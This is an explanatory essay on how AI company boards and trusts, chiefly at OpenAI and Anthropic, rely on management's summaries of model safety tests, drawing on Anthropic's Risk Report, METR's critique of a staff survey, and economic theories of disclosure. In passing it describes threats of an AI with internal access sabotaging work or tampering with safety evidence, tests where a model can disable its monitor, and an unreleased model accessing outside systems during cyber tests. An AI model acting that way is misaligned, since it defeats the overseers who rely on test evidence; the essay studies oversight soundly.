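# How AI company boards depend on management's summaries of model safety tests

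## The overseers and the tests they depend on

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one before release, partly to find out whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. At some of these companies, a group of directors or trustees can hold back the release if the results are bad. These overseers do not build or test the models themselves, so most of what they know about a test comes from management, meaning the executives and the staff who report to them, including the company's safety teams.

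OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published in September around the launch of its o1 model, describes one such arrangement. Company leadership briefs the board's Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations for each major release, and the committee, along with the full board, can delay the release until the company has dealt with any safety concerns. For o1, the committee reviewed the test results and the criteria OpenAI had used to judge the model fit for launch. OpenAI had therefore set the criteria for its own model, and the leadership that briefed the committee was also responsible for revenue. The committee also hears regularly from OpenAI's safety and security teams, but those teams work for the same leadership.

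The difficulty would remain even if managers were completely honest, because every briefing leaves something out and listeners cannot easily tell what. Nothing here implies that anyone misled the committee.

### Who the overseers are

The legal position of OpenAI's committee has changed since 2024. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholder returns. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in exchange for 20 concessions, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, has tracked what happened to them. The committee now belongs to the board of the nonprofit that sits above the corporation. It can require the corporation to reduce a risk, even by halting a model's release, and its chair has testified that it has formally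 asked for delays. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the stockholders' financial interests.

The committee has the right to approve the corporation's actions "relating to safety and security". According to Not For Private Gain, as of September 2026 OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets those words or released the board document that sets out the committee's authority. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee must consent to, for example, a decision about how to test an unreleased model inside the company.

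In 2024 OpenAI named four members: Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee and directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. A fifth member, Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026. He researches AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he hoped to bring expertise to the committee, and that the AI industry in general, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His arrival may also matter for independence, because until then Kolter was the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board but not the corporation's, and the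 agreements with the attorneys general call for at least one more such director within a year of the restructuring.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides oversight between its board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company filed for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes how the trust works. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. Their special class of stock, Class T, carries no economic rights but lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves and would have to act through the directors they elect. Trustees also often attend board meetings and give advice on policy and safety, according to the reporter Cory Weinberg, who cited a person familiar with the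 matter.

Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, chairs the trust. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, was joining as two founding trustees left. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July, when Anthropic (2026) described the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. According to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*, the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October, and the national security expert Richard Fontaine is also a trustee.

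Below the trust, Anthropic's board has its own safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, lists two members: Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an aggregator's summary and so weaker evidence than the filing, describes a board of seven. The trust elects three directors, the other shareholders elect three, and the trust nominates the seventh only with the consent of a board committee that the founders are likely to control. If that is right, the trust's majority depends partly on the founders,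 whom it exists to check. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

Less is known about board oversight at the other large developers. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, a listed company whose board also answers for search, advertising and cloud computing. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of its shares, as Weinberg notes, and Elon Musk holds supervoting shares in SpaceX, which now owns his AI developer xAI. Outsiders can tell from these facts who could outvote whom, but not whether any director at the three companies sees safety results before a model is released or, like OpenAI's committee, has the right to stop the release.

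### What the tests measure

An evaluation is a structured test of a model, and the evaluations that reach a board come in three kinds that answer different questions.

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do when asked. A tester might give the model a program with a hidden security flaw, then record whether the model finds the flaw and writes a working attack.

Behaviour evaluations measure what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. Researchers often call this the model's "propensity". A tester might give the model a routine coding job in a setting where it can switch off the software that monitors it, and count how often it does so.

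Safeguard evaluations test the protections around a model. Testers act as attackers and try to jailbreak the model, which means getting past its refusals and filters. They report how many attempts succeeded and how much effort each took.

An argument that a model is safe usually combines several kinds of evidence, and the mix changes as models improve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows this change in its treatment of the danger that an AI system with wide access inside a company might sabotage the company's work, for example by tampering with the evidence people use to judge its safety. While models are weak, a developer can rely mainly on capability results showing that the model could not carry out serious sabotage even if it tried. Once a model could, the developer has to rely more on monitoring, restricting the model's access, and evidence that the model has no propensity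 to deceive or sabotage. A director who hears only that a model "passed its sabotage evaluation" does not know whether management is making a claim about what the model can do or what it tends to do, which require quite different evidence.

### Frameworks, thresholds and reports

A developer's safety framework sets out what should follow from test results. It is a published policy that ties levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, to required safeguards and decisions. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, now in version 3.4, and OpenAI's is its Preparedness Framework. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For these models, the company's plans include automated filters on dangerous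 requests, access controls, and payments to outsiders who find ways round the defences.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is far from anything a single test measures. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which the policy takes to mean within a factor of five. It will also treat it as met if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons that probably include the automation of research. "Dramatically" here means that a year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Because yearly gains multiply, doubling the rate of progress would mean a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold in one year, rather than 18-fold.

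To decide whether that has happened, someone must estimate the baseline, compare the current rate with it, and judge how much of the difference comes from automation rather than extra staff or computing power. No test gives the answer directly. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and asks for strong arguments instead. This is reasonable given the state of the science, but it makes the decision depend less on measurement and more on judgment, and management makes that judgment first.

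A framework also does not always bind a company tightly. Anthropic's current policy separates what the company plans to do by itself from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to follow alone. Not For Private Gain found that when OpenAI rated its model Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, OpenAI's framework did not yet specify any safeguards for models at that level. The company had by then paused some training and testing and was devising protections as it went. An overseer would have had little in the published framework to check management's plan against.

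Test results reach the public, and often the overseers, in two kinds of document, both written by the developer. A system card accompanies a particular model. OpenAI says its system cards outline a model's capabilities and risks, include results from outside testers and describe the measures taken in response. A risk report is broader and makes more of an argument. Anthropic uses the term for a report that covers the safety of its models at the time of publication and explains how their capabilities, the specific ways they might cause harm and the protections in place fit together. The report then assesses the overall level of risk and gives the company's reasons for thinking that the benefits justify it. Anthropic removes some details, such as information about training methods, before publishing these reports.

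### Power, information and skill

Much of the coverage of Anthropic's filing has been about who elects the directors and who can outvote the founders. Rohan Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target, which is a fair worry about any of these bodies. But even a committee with complete and secure authority to stop a release can lack the information it needs to decide when to do so and the skill to interpret that information.

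Suppose management tells a committee that a new model stayed below the company's threshold for cyberattacks. The committee may have the authority to say no, but to decide whether it should, it would need to know what the tasks were, how many attempts the model had at each, who ran the test and whether an earlier version of the model did better. Someone could in principle hand over that information in an afternoon. Members would also need the skill to see that a low score means little if the testers gave the model one attempt and no tools. (Testers' efforts to bring out a model's full ability are called elicitation.) A committee can have authority, information or skill without the other two. For example, a trustee may be able to replace most of a board without ever having read a test transcript. An outside evaluator may have read thousands of them but have no vote.

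The two companies chose overseers with different skills. OpenAI's committee includes a machine learning professor and, since September, an alignment researcher. The people on Anthropic's trust and its safety committee come mostly from public life, business and other sciences, and Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That description seems right, but it may undersell the trustees, since much of a judge's or central banker's job is weighing specialist evidence they could not have produced themselves. A professor who sees only a summary can ask better questions about it, but has no more data than the other members. OpenAI's committee consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to support its oversight work.

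Overseers who want to form their own view have three possible sources of evidence. They can read the company's system cards, risk reports and briefings. They can send the model inputs and read its outputs (black-box access). Or they can use deeper access, either to the model's internal parameters and activations (white-box access) or to records such as test transcripts, training details and incident logs (documentary access).

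In the autumn of 2026, two AI companies began to offer outside evaluators deeper access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive access like an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. OpenAI's list of what it offers them, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, includes source code, training and evaluation data, and conversations with the researchers responsible. Both companies opened these records to outside specialists, so a director who wants to benefit from them will depend on what the specialists report.

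## How test results become a board paper

Testing an AI model produces a long record of what the model did, and directors may eventually read one line about it. Staff and executives make many choices in between, and each choice leaves something out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is a useful example because it explains where much of its evidence came from. The report deals mostly with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model.

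### From a test to a score

The company's staff decide which tests to run, and cost affects their choice. In one of Anthropic's trials, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet but no Claude model, while the other had Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans. The group with Claude scored 63% and the other group scored 25%. The ratio was about 2.5, below the threshold of 2.8 that Anthropic had set.

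The trial used Claude Opus 4, an older model. Anthropic did not repeat it for Opus 4.6, because that model already had the stronger safeguards and the company saves these expensive trials for weaker models whose safeguards are still in question. It put the older result in the table for Opus 4.6, with a note explaining the substitution. Saving the trials for weaker models seems a sensible way to spend money, but if someone copies the number onto a slide without the note, a director will think the company ran the trial on Opus 4.6.

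Testers then decide how hard to push the model, including how many attempts it gets. Opus 4.6 scored 0.912 on one set of virology tasks, where a task counted as a success if any of five attempts worked. Suppose each attempt independently has a 38% chance of succeeding. The chance that all five fail is 0.62⁵, or about 0.09, so the model will succeed at least once about 91% of the time. A model that usually fails on a single try can therefore score 0.91. Five attempts may be the right number, since an attacker could also try five times, but a director cannot interpret the score without knowing how many attempts were allowed.

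A transcript records each step the model took during a test. Staff or grading software then reduce it to a mark, which usually omits the reason for a failure. A model that lacked the necessary knowledge and a model that made one careless slip get the same zero, though the second is much closer to succeeding. Such omissions can also make the risk look higher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic privately sent METR examples of Opus 4.6's mistakes, along with other material, and that this was meaningful extra evidence that the risk was lower.

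An average score also leaves out which problems the model solved in each run. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 hard software problems. It may have solved roughly the same 21 every time, or a different set in each run, in which case it could solve many more than 21 with repeated attempts.

Someone then has to compare the scores with a threshold. One of Anthropic's internal test suites measured how well a model could do AI research by itself. The suite's designer had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out the model being equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, so the suite could no longer rule out equivalence, though the score did not show equivalence either. Anthropic published the score and relied on other evidence to conclude that the model was far from automating the company's research. It also conceded that Opus 4.6 might be approaching the level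 of entry-level researchers on well-defined tasks, and that the remaining gap was getting harder to demonstrate with concrete tests.

The summary table at the front of the report gives Anthropic's view that the model is "far from being able to fully automate" research, followed by the risk rating. It omits both the score and the concession, so a director who read only the table would not know that one of the company's tests was no longer reassuring.

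### Who signs off at Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since July 2026, Anthropic has its own experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. They ask colleagues to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence, and may revise the draft in response. They usually ask trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and the feedback then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the development or release plans that depend on it can go ahead.

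The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report only after the executives have approved it, along with the executives' decision and the internal feedback. The feedback may be the most useful part, because it lets overseers see where staff disagreed. Anthropic does not specify in its policy whether the board and trust get the full comments or a summary. It lists outside feedback among the papers for the executives, but not among those for the board and trust.

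Colleagues may settle a concern in conversation and leave no written record, or they may not settle it at all. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, an early trial of the format in 2025, had two sets of reviewers. Its team disagreed with some of their concerns and published the report without waiting for consensus. The team also published both reviews, one from Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team and one from METR. Anyone who read all three documents could see the disagreements, but someone who read only the main report would have learned much less about them.

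A Risk Report needs explicit approval from the board and trust only when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. A marginal risk argument is that, although AI systems like the company's own may be dangerous, the company adds little to the danger other developers have already created. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe a similar rule in the version of the policy Anthropic adopted in February.

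Management's risk rating helps determine whether a company's overseers get a vote. In February, Anthropic judged that the risk from automated research would be very low even if every developer had similar models and practices. It therefore did not need a marginal risk argument for that category. Such an argument would have been the reason to ask for the board's approval. If staff had judged the industry-wide risk to be high, the board and trust might have had to approve the decision.

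A board that is only notified of a decision keeps its legal power over the chief executive, but the decision goes ahead unless someone objects, rather than waiting for the directors to approve it. The objector would have to find a flaw in a document that two senior executives have already accepted. Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, suggest that Anthropic could require board sign-off before it deploys any model above a certain capability level. They think this would make the company more accountable and add relatively little burden. That seems right, given how much the current arrangement depends on overseers spotting problems themselves.

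Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with every model, so a report will often cover models that the public is already using. It also promises to brief its Long-Term Benefit Trust regularly on training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses, and those briefings may come before the report. When Anthropic arranges a full outside review, it sends the report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and trust, then asks for comments within 30 days. The board and trust can therefore finish reading the report before any outside criticism arrives. Anthropic says it will try to reverse this order.

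Two other provisions could reveal an omission. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and some of them will know the underlying tests well enough to notice what is missing. The trust can also request an outside review of all or part of a report. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 edition, and that he thinks it should at least do so next time.

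### OpenAI's route to its committee

OpenAI's evidence goes through an extra group, the Safety Advisory Group, on its way to the board. In an early version of its safety framework, OpenAI had a Preparedness team run the evaluations and send the group regular reports that included a summary of the latest evidence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced that version, describes the group as made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group approves the company's accounts of how each kind of severe harm could come about and recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

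By the time the committee is involved, one set of people has summarised the tests, a second has turned the summary into a recommendation, and a third has decided what to do. If the advisory group wanted stronger safeguards and the leadership refused, a committee that heard only the final decision and the scores supporting it would not know that the two had disagreed. The committee formally has a stronger position than Anthropic's board does under the Responsible Scaling Policy, because the committee can delay a release. To use that power well, its members need to see both the advisory group's recommendation and the leadership's response.

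OpenAI's thresholds also leave a lot to judgment. One way for a model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a system must be to count as "hardened". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company first judged only that Astra might meet this threshold, then rated it Critical after more evaluations. A committee that received only the new rating would not see how close the decision had been.

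OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and the company is now revising it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in a separate document about new legal requirements. By August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was preparing another version, after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal cyber tests. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to formalize this practice. If the committee received those documents, it could examine the company's reasoning while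 a model was still in training.

### A survey of 16 staff

The section on automated research in Anthropic's February report shows how much can change between raw survey answers and a board-level conclusion. Anthropic wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 could speed up research enough to cause a catastrophe, for example by upsetting the balance of power between countries. The model had scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal suite and had passed the 0.6 mark on another. According to METR, Anthropic therefore relied primarily on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff.

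The main question was whether Opus 4.6, given some improvements to its tools and the software around it, could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher (grade L4) at Anthropic within three months. Eleven people chose the lowest answer on the form, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five gave some other answer.

Anthropic contacted those five individually. It later said in the Opus 4.6 system card that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four ended up at "unlikely". The fifth never directly answered the question, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

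In the Risk Report, Anthropic summed up the result in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." The report omits the five original answers and the follow-up, both of which Anthropic had disclosed in the system card. On the next page, it rates the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low" because of the model's limited capabilities. The summary table at the front repeats this rating without mentioning the survey.

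The sentence is also inaccurate. METR proposed saying instead that one participant had not directly answered, and that the other fifteen had put the chance below 50% after follow-up. METR also found a smaller discrepancy. The survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the software around the model, but Anthropic left out "modest" in the report. This made the result look slightly stronger than it was, since someone who doubts that modest improvements would be enough may still think that large ones would be.

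METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review on 27 April 2026, under terms that let the company veto publication. The original version covers the report as it then stood. The updated version leaves out two complaints because METR expected Anthropic to address them by making a missing answer clear and adding the word "modest".

### What the survey could and could not show

METR had more serious doubts about what the survey could establish even with a correct count. The most important was that the answer options were too coarse. If all fifteen people had thought there was a 1% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, they would have ticked "unlikely". They would have ticked the same box if they had all put the chance at 49%, and Anthropic could have written the same sentence about them.

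These are estimates of the same event, so the natural way to combine them is to average them, which would give 1% in the first case and 49% in the second. An average of 1% would support a "very low" rating fairly well, while 49% would mean that the company's own staff thought the event almost as likely as not. A careful reader could have learned from the report that the question used a 50% cut-off, but not that the form offered nothing lower. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", meaning less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

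The follow-up was also selective, because Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied higher risk. If two people misread the question and overstated the risk, while two others misread it and understated the risk, contacting only the first two corrects half the mistakes and shifts the overall result towards low risk. METR also thought that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to believe that anyone at Anthropic had pressed employees strongly, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

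The form's wording may have influenced staff's answers. Its title referred to "ASL 4", a higher tier of safeguards in Anthropic's earlier policy, and its opening line described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling that tier in or out. The table with the key question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought it reasonable to mention the survey's purpose, but worried that the wording invited answers that understated the model's capabilities.

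Sixteen people is also a small sample. If 83% of the whole staff would say "unlikely", the chance that 16 randomly chosen employees would all say so is 0.83¹⁶, or about 5%, so even a unanimous answer would not rule out 17% of the staff disagreeing. The sample was also not random, because Anthropic had deliberately included people from infrastructure and maintenance roles to make it more representative. Some respondents had used versions of the model other than the final one.

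METR considered the follow-up, the framing and the sample size minor issues. It was more concerned about whether people can judge such things at all. Its own controlled trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can accurately report how AI affects their work. It especially doubted that staff who had spent little time with a model could estimate the most it might do with the best tools and prompting. In the same survey, staff estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity ran from 30% to 700%. Differences between their jobs would explain some of that range, but it does not suggest that they judged productivity by the same standard.

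In Anthropic's favour, the survey asked about a relatively easy feat. Williams and Freund explain that the company's earlier policy set a threshold at a model that could do the job of an entry-level remote researcher, while the February policy set a much higher one, at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one year. If staff had confidently ruled out the easier feat, that would have been good evidence that the model was far from the harder one.

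METR replied that partial automation could also be dangerous. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the research direction, progress could still speed up enormously. Anthropic had also used AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons development. METR thought this was probably right but wanted to see an argument for it.

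METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It had its own test results, and by April the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. METR added that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. The board and trust did not have those months of public use to consider in February. If they relied on the report alone, they were relying on evidence that specialists later judged inadequate, although the conclusion happened to be correct.

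### Honest compression and slanted framing

No board can read everything, so a summary can leave things out without being dishonest. A reasonable test of a summary is whether directors would change their minds if they saw what it omitted. It also helps to check whether the omissions all favor the same conclusion, since someone cutting only to save space should drop some good news as well as bad.

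Much of the February report passes. Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.6 had exceeded the 0.6 mark, although this weakened its case, and left out examples of mistakes that would have supported it. It also gave the range of productivity estimates and admitted to low confidence in its measurements of how fast its models were improving. METR found that the report's summaries of the survey and of those measurements were generally consistent with the private information it received.

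The sentence about the survey is worse. Counting the missing answer as a "no", dropping "modest" and leaving out the five original answers all made the model look less capable. So did the wording of the form and the decision to question only the people who had given worrying answers. Nothing in METR's account shows that anyone intended this. A more ordinary explanation is that people who already believe a model is far from a threshold tend to read a surprising answer as a misunderstanding and an expected one as correct. They may be right about the model, as Anthropic's staff seem to have been. But directors who receive only the finished sentence cannot tell whether the survey tested this belief or mostly reflected it.

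A fairer version would have been only slightly longer. Anthropic could have written that the lowest answer available was a chance below 50%, that five of the 16 staff at first gave a higher answer, and that after follow-up 15 gave the lowest and one never directly answered. A director who read that would at least have known to ask how far below 50% the staff thought the chance was.

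## Why directors know less than managers

Anthropic's summary of its staff survey was inaccurate, but nothing in METR's account suggests that anyone meant to mislead the board. Economists have mostly studied a different case, where managers stand to lose something if directors learn too much. Their theories explain how directors can stay badly informed even when they know what managers want.

### When a stricter board hears less

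Directors advise the chief executive and monitor them, stepping in when the chief executive is about to make a bad choice for the company. Directors do both jobs better when they know more, but they get much of their information from the chief executive. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2007) modeled how this arrangement affects a chief executive's willingness to share information.

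In one theory of boards, chief executives like advice because it leads to better decisions, but they dislike losing control. They may want different projects than shareholders do, enjoy being in charge, or lose some of their staff's respect when the board overrules them. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice but also makes the board more likely to step in, because directors who understand the options can choose well themselves.

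Suppose good advice is worth 6 units to a chief executive, and losing control of a decision costs 100. With a fairly friendly board, sharing what they know raises the chance of losing control by 4 percentage points, for an expected cost of 4, so they share. In the theory, a board that is twice as independent reacts twice as strongly to new information. The expected cost is now 8, and the chief executive keeps quiet. (These numbers are only an illustration, and they leave out a smaller benefit of sharing: if the board is going to take over anyway, the chief executive would rather it knew what it was doing.)

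If a board is so strict that the chief executive stops sharing information, it knows only what it can find out by itself. Shareholders may therefore do better with a board that is somewhat less independent. But if a chief executive values control so highly that they would share information only with a very weak board, shareholders may prefer a fully independent board, even though it would be told nothing. In an earlier version of the paper, Adams and Ferreira (2005) concluded that making boards more independent does not improve governance enough unless they also get better access to information.

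Some countries, including Germany, split the jobs of advising and monitoring between a management board and a supervisory board. In the theory, chief executives then speak freely to the board that advises them, but still withhold information from the supervisors if they value control enough. Anthropic's trustees do some of both jobs, since they elect directors and give advice.

Adams and Ferreira assume that directors can't get the information they need by demanding it and punishing anyone who withholds it, because they spend too little time at the company to know what to ask for. That is plausible for AI safety, since a director can't demand the results of a test she has never heard of.

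The theory should not reassure anyone who already has a friendly board, because a chief executive who wants less scrutiny would choose the same directors as one who wants better conversations. *External Networking*, a study of directors with ties to the chief executive, considers both explanations. The safer lesson is that a board should secure its own sources of information as it becomes stricter.

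### How much a biased manager can credibly say

In Adams and Ferreira's model, the chief executive either shares information with the board or withholds it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied how much information gets through when the speaker has an interest in the outcome and the listener cannot check what is said. Economists call this "cheap talk" because the speaker gives up nothing by speaking.

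Suppose the true risk from a new AI model is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only management knows the number. The board wants its response to match the risk, so that a risk of 0.6 gets a response of 0.6. Management wants the response to be 0.1 lower than the risk, perhaps because safeguards delay the launch, and the board knows about this preference. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the response it wants and the one the board chooses.

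Management cannot credibly report the exact number. If the board believed the reported number, management would do better to subtract 0.1, reporting 0.5 when the true number was 0.6. The board would expect this and add 0.1 back, which would give management a reason to subtract more. This would continue until the board had no reason to believe any figure.

A vaguer report can be credible. Suppose management says "low" when the risk is below 0.7 and "high" when it is above. The board responds to the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.35 for "low" and 0.85 for "high". At a risk of exactly 0.7, management wants a response of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either word. At 0.75 it wants 0.65, which is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so it truthfully says "high" even though the board's response will be stronger than it wants.

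A cut-off in the middle of the scale would not work. The board would respond to "low" with 0.25 and to "high" with 0.75. At a risk of 0.55, management would want a response of 0.45, which is closer to 0.25, so it would say "low" when it was supposed to say "high". To keep management honest, "low" has to cover 70% of the scale. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare covers the reverse case, in which the adviser wants a higher response than the decision-maker does.

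Management cannot credibly use a third word. Each band of risk has to be narrower than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4 here. Two bands fit, with widths of 0.7 and 0.3, but three would need impossible widths of about 0.73, 0.33 and −0.07. Under the formulas in *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017), a third word becomes credible once the bias falls below 1/12, or about 0.083. With a bias of 0.01, management could use seven. As the bias grows, the cut-off between the two bands rises, reaching 1 when the bias is 0.25. From there on, management would say "low" whatever the risk, and the board would learn nothing. The company could still print five risk categories on its form, but a board that understood the bias would not take the distinctions at face value.

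The board in this example knows how management chooses its words, so its response is right on average but loses precision. Its typical error (the root mean square) is about 0.18 with the two words, compared with about 0.29 if it had no report.

Management also loses, because with two words the board's response is typically about 0.2 away from what management wants. If management could report the exact number and the board believed it, the response would always be 0.1 away. Both sides would therefore gain if management could commit in advance to reporting the exact number, but in this kind of theory it cannot, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. A real board could get closer to exact reporting by agreeing on a detailed reporting form before anyone knows the results, provided someone checks that management fills it in truthfully.

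The limit of 0.25 also applies only to a single report. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) studies exchanges of several rounds in which chance helps decide whether the conversation continues. These can stay informative up to a bias of about 0.35. Few board meetings work like that, but the result is a reason to doubt that a board can learn as much from one memo as from a longer exchange.

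Aybas and Callander (2024) note that in theories like Crawford and Sobel's, the expert knows only one thing that the decision-maker does not. If management's preferred response were always 0.1 below the board's, a board that learned it could add 0.1 to find its own. But managers at an AI company know many separate things, such as how hard testers pushed the model, which results surprised them and which safeguards are unfinished. A board could not work out any of these from management's preferred launch date.

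### When managers can prove what they say

Unlike a risk rating, which is only a claim, an unaltered test transcript is evidence of what happened in the test. Management can keep the transcript from the board but cannot change what happened. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* separates cheap talk from research on information that people can withhold but not falsify, and traces that research to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981.

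Suppose management has a test result that rates a model's risk on a scale from 0 to 1, and wants the board to think the risk is as low as possible. If the board assumed an average risk of 0.5 whenever it heard nothing, management would show any result below 0.5. The board would then take silence to mean a result between 0.5 and 1 and assume 0.75, so management would also have to show any result below 0.75. As this reasoning repeats, the board comes to treat silence as the worst possible result, and so learns the result without having to trust anyone.

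This works only if managers can prove what they want the board to believe. In lecture slides also called *Cheap Talk*, Sobel (2007) considers a sender who wants to seem higher on some scale than they are. The receiver learns the sender's exact position if the sender can prove that it is at least that high, but the extra evidence does not help if the sender can prove only that it is no higher.

AI developers want their models to seem less dangerous, but capability evaluations are often better at proving danger than safety. A successful cyberattack in a test proves that the model can do at least that much, whereas a failed attempt may only mean that the testers gave up too early. A company with a safe model may therefore have no conclusive proof of its safety, and its board cannot infer from the lack of proof that the model is dangerous.

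The board also has to know that a result exists. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 why disclosure can break down when the board does not know this. Suppose test results measure risk and are spread evenly from 0 to 1. There is a one-in-four chance that management has no result, and it cannot prove that it has none. If it has a result, it discloses anything below 2/3 and hides the rest. When management reports nothing, half the time it has no result, and the average risk is 1/2. The other half of the time it is hiding a bad result, and the average risk is 5/6. The board cannot tell these cases apart, so it responds as if the risk were the average of the two, 2/3, even when management is hiding a result of 0.95.

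Directors could narrow this gap by asking for a list of planned tests in advance, since silence about a listed test would then look suspicious. The list would not cover tests that management chose not to plan. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018) considers why anyone would pay for a finding they would then want to withhold. If a rougher study costs less, they can do that instead and report all of it. Managers could therefore tell the board everything they found, having chosen not to look closely.

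Anthropic may have had good reasons for not repeating its biological weapons trial on Opus 4.6, but the board had to rely on the company that made the decision to explain them. Overseers who want to know about tests that were not run need someone independent to tell them which tests a careful developer would have run.

### What studies of real boards found

Most empirical research on boards concerns ordinary companies, and it is hard to interpret because companies choose their directors. If a struggling company appoints outsiders to rescue it, the outsiders will appear to have caused the trouble. In a survey of the field, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach warn that the results of many studies reflect both how companies select directors and what those directors do. According to Wintoki (2019), large studies covering the decades before the US reforms of the early 2000s generally found no systematic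 link between a board's independence and its company's performance.

In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) largely avoided the selection problem by studying companies that new regulations had forced to add outside directors. After more outsiders joined the board, performance improved at companies they could easily learn about but got worse where information was hard to get, so an average across all companies could hide both effects.

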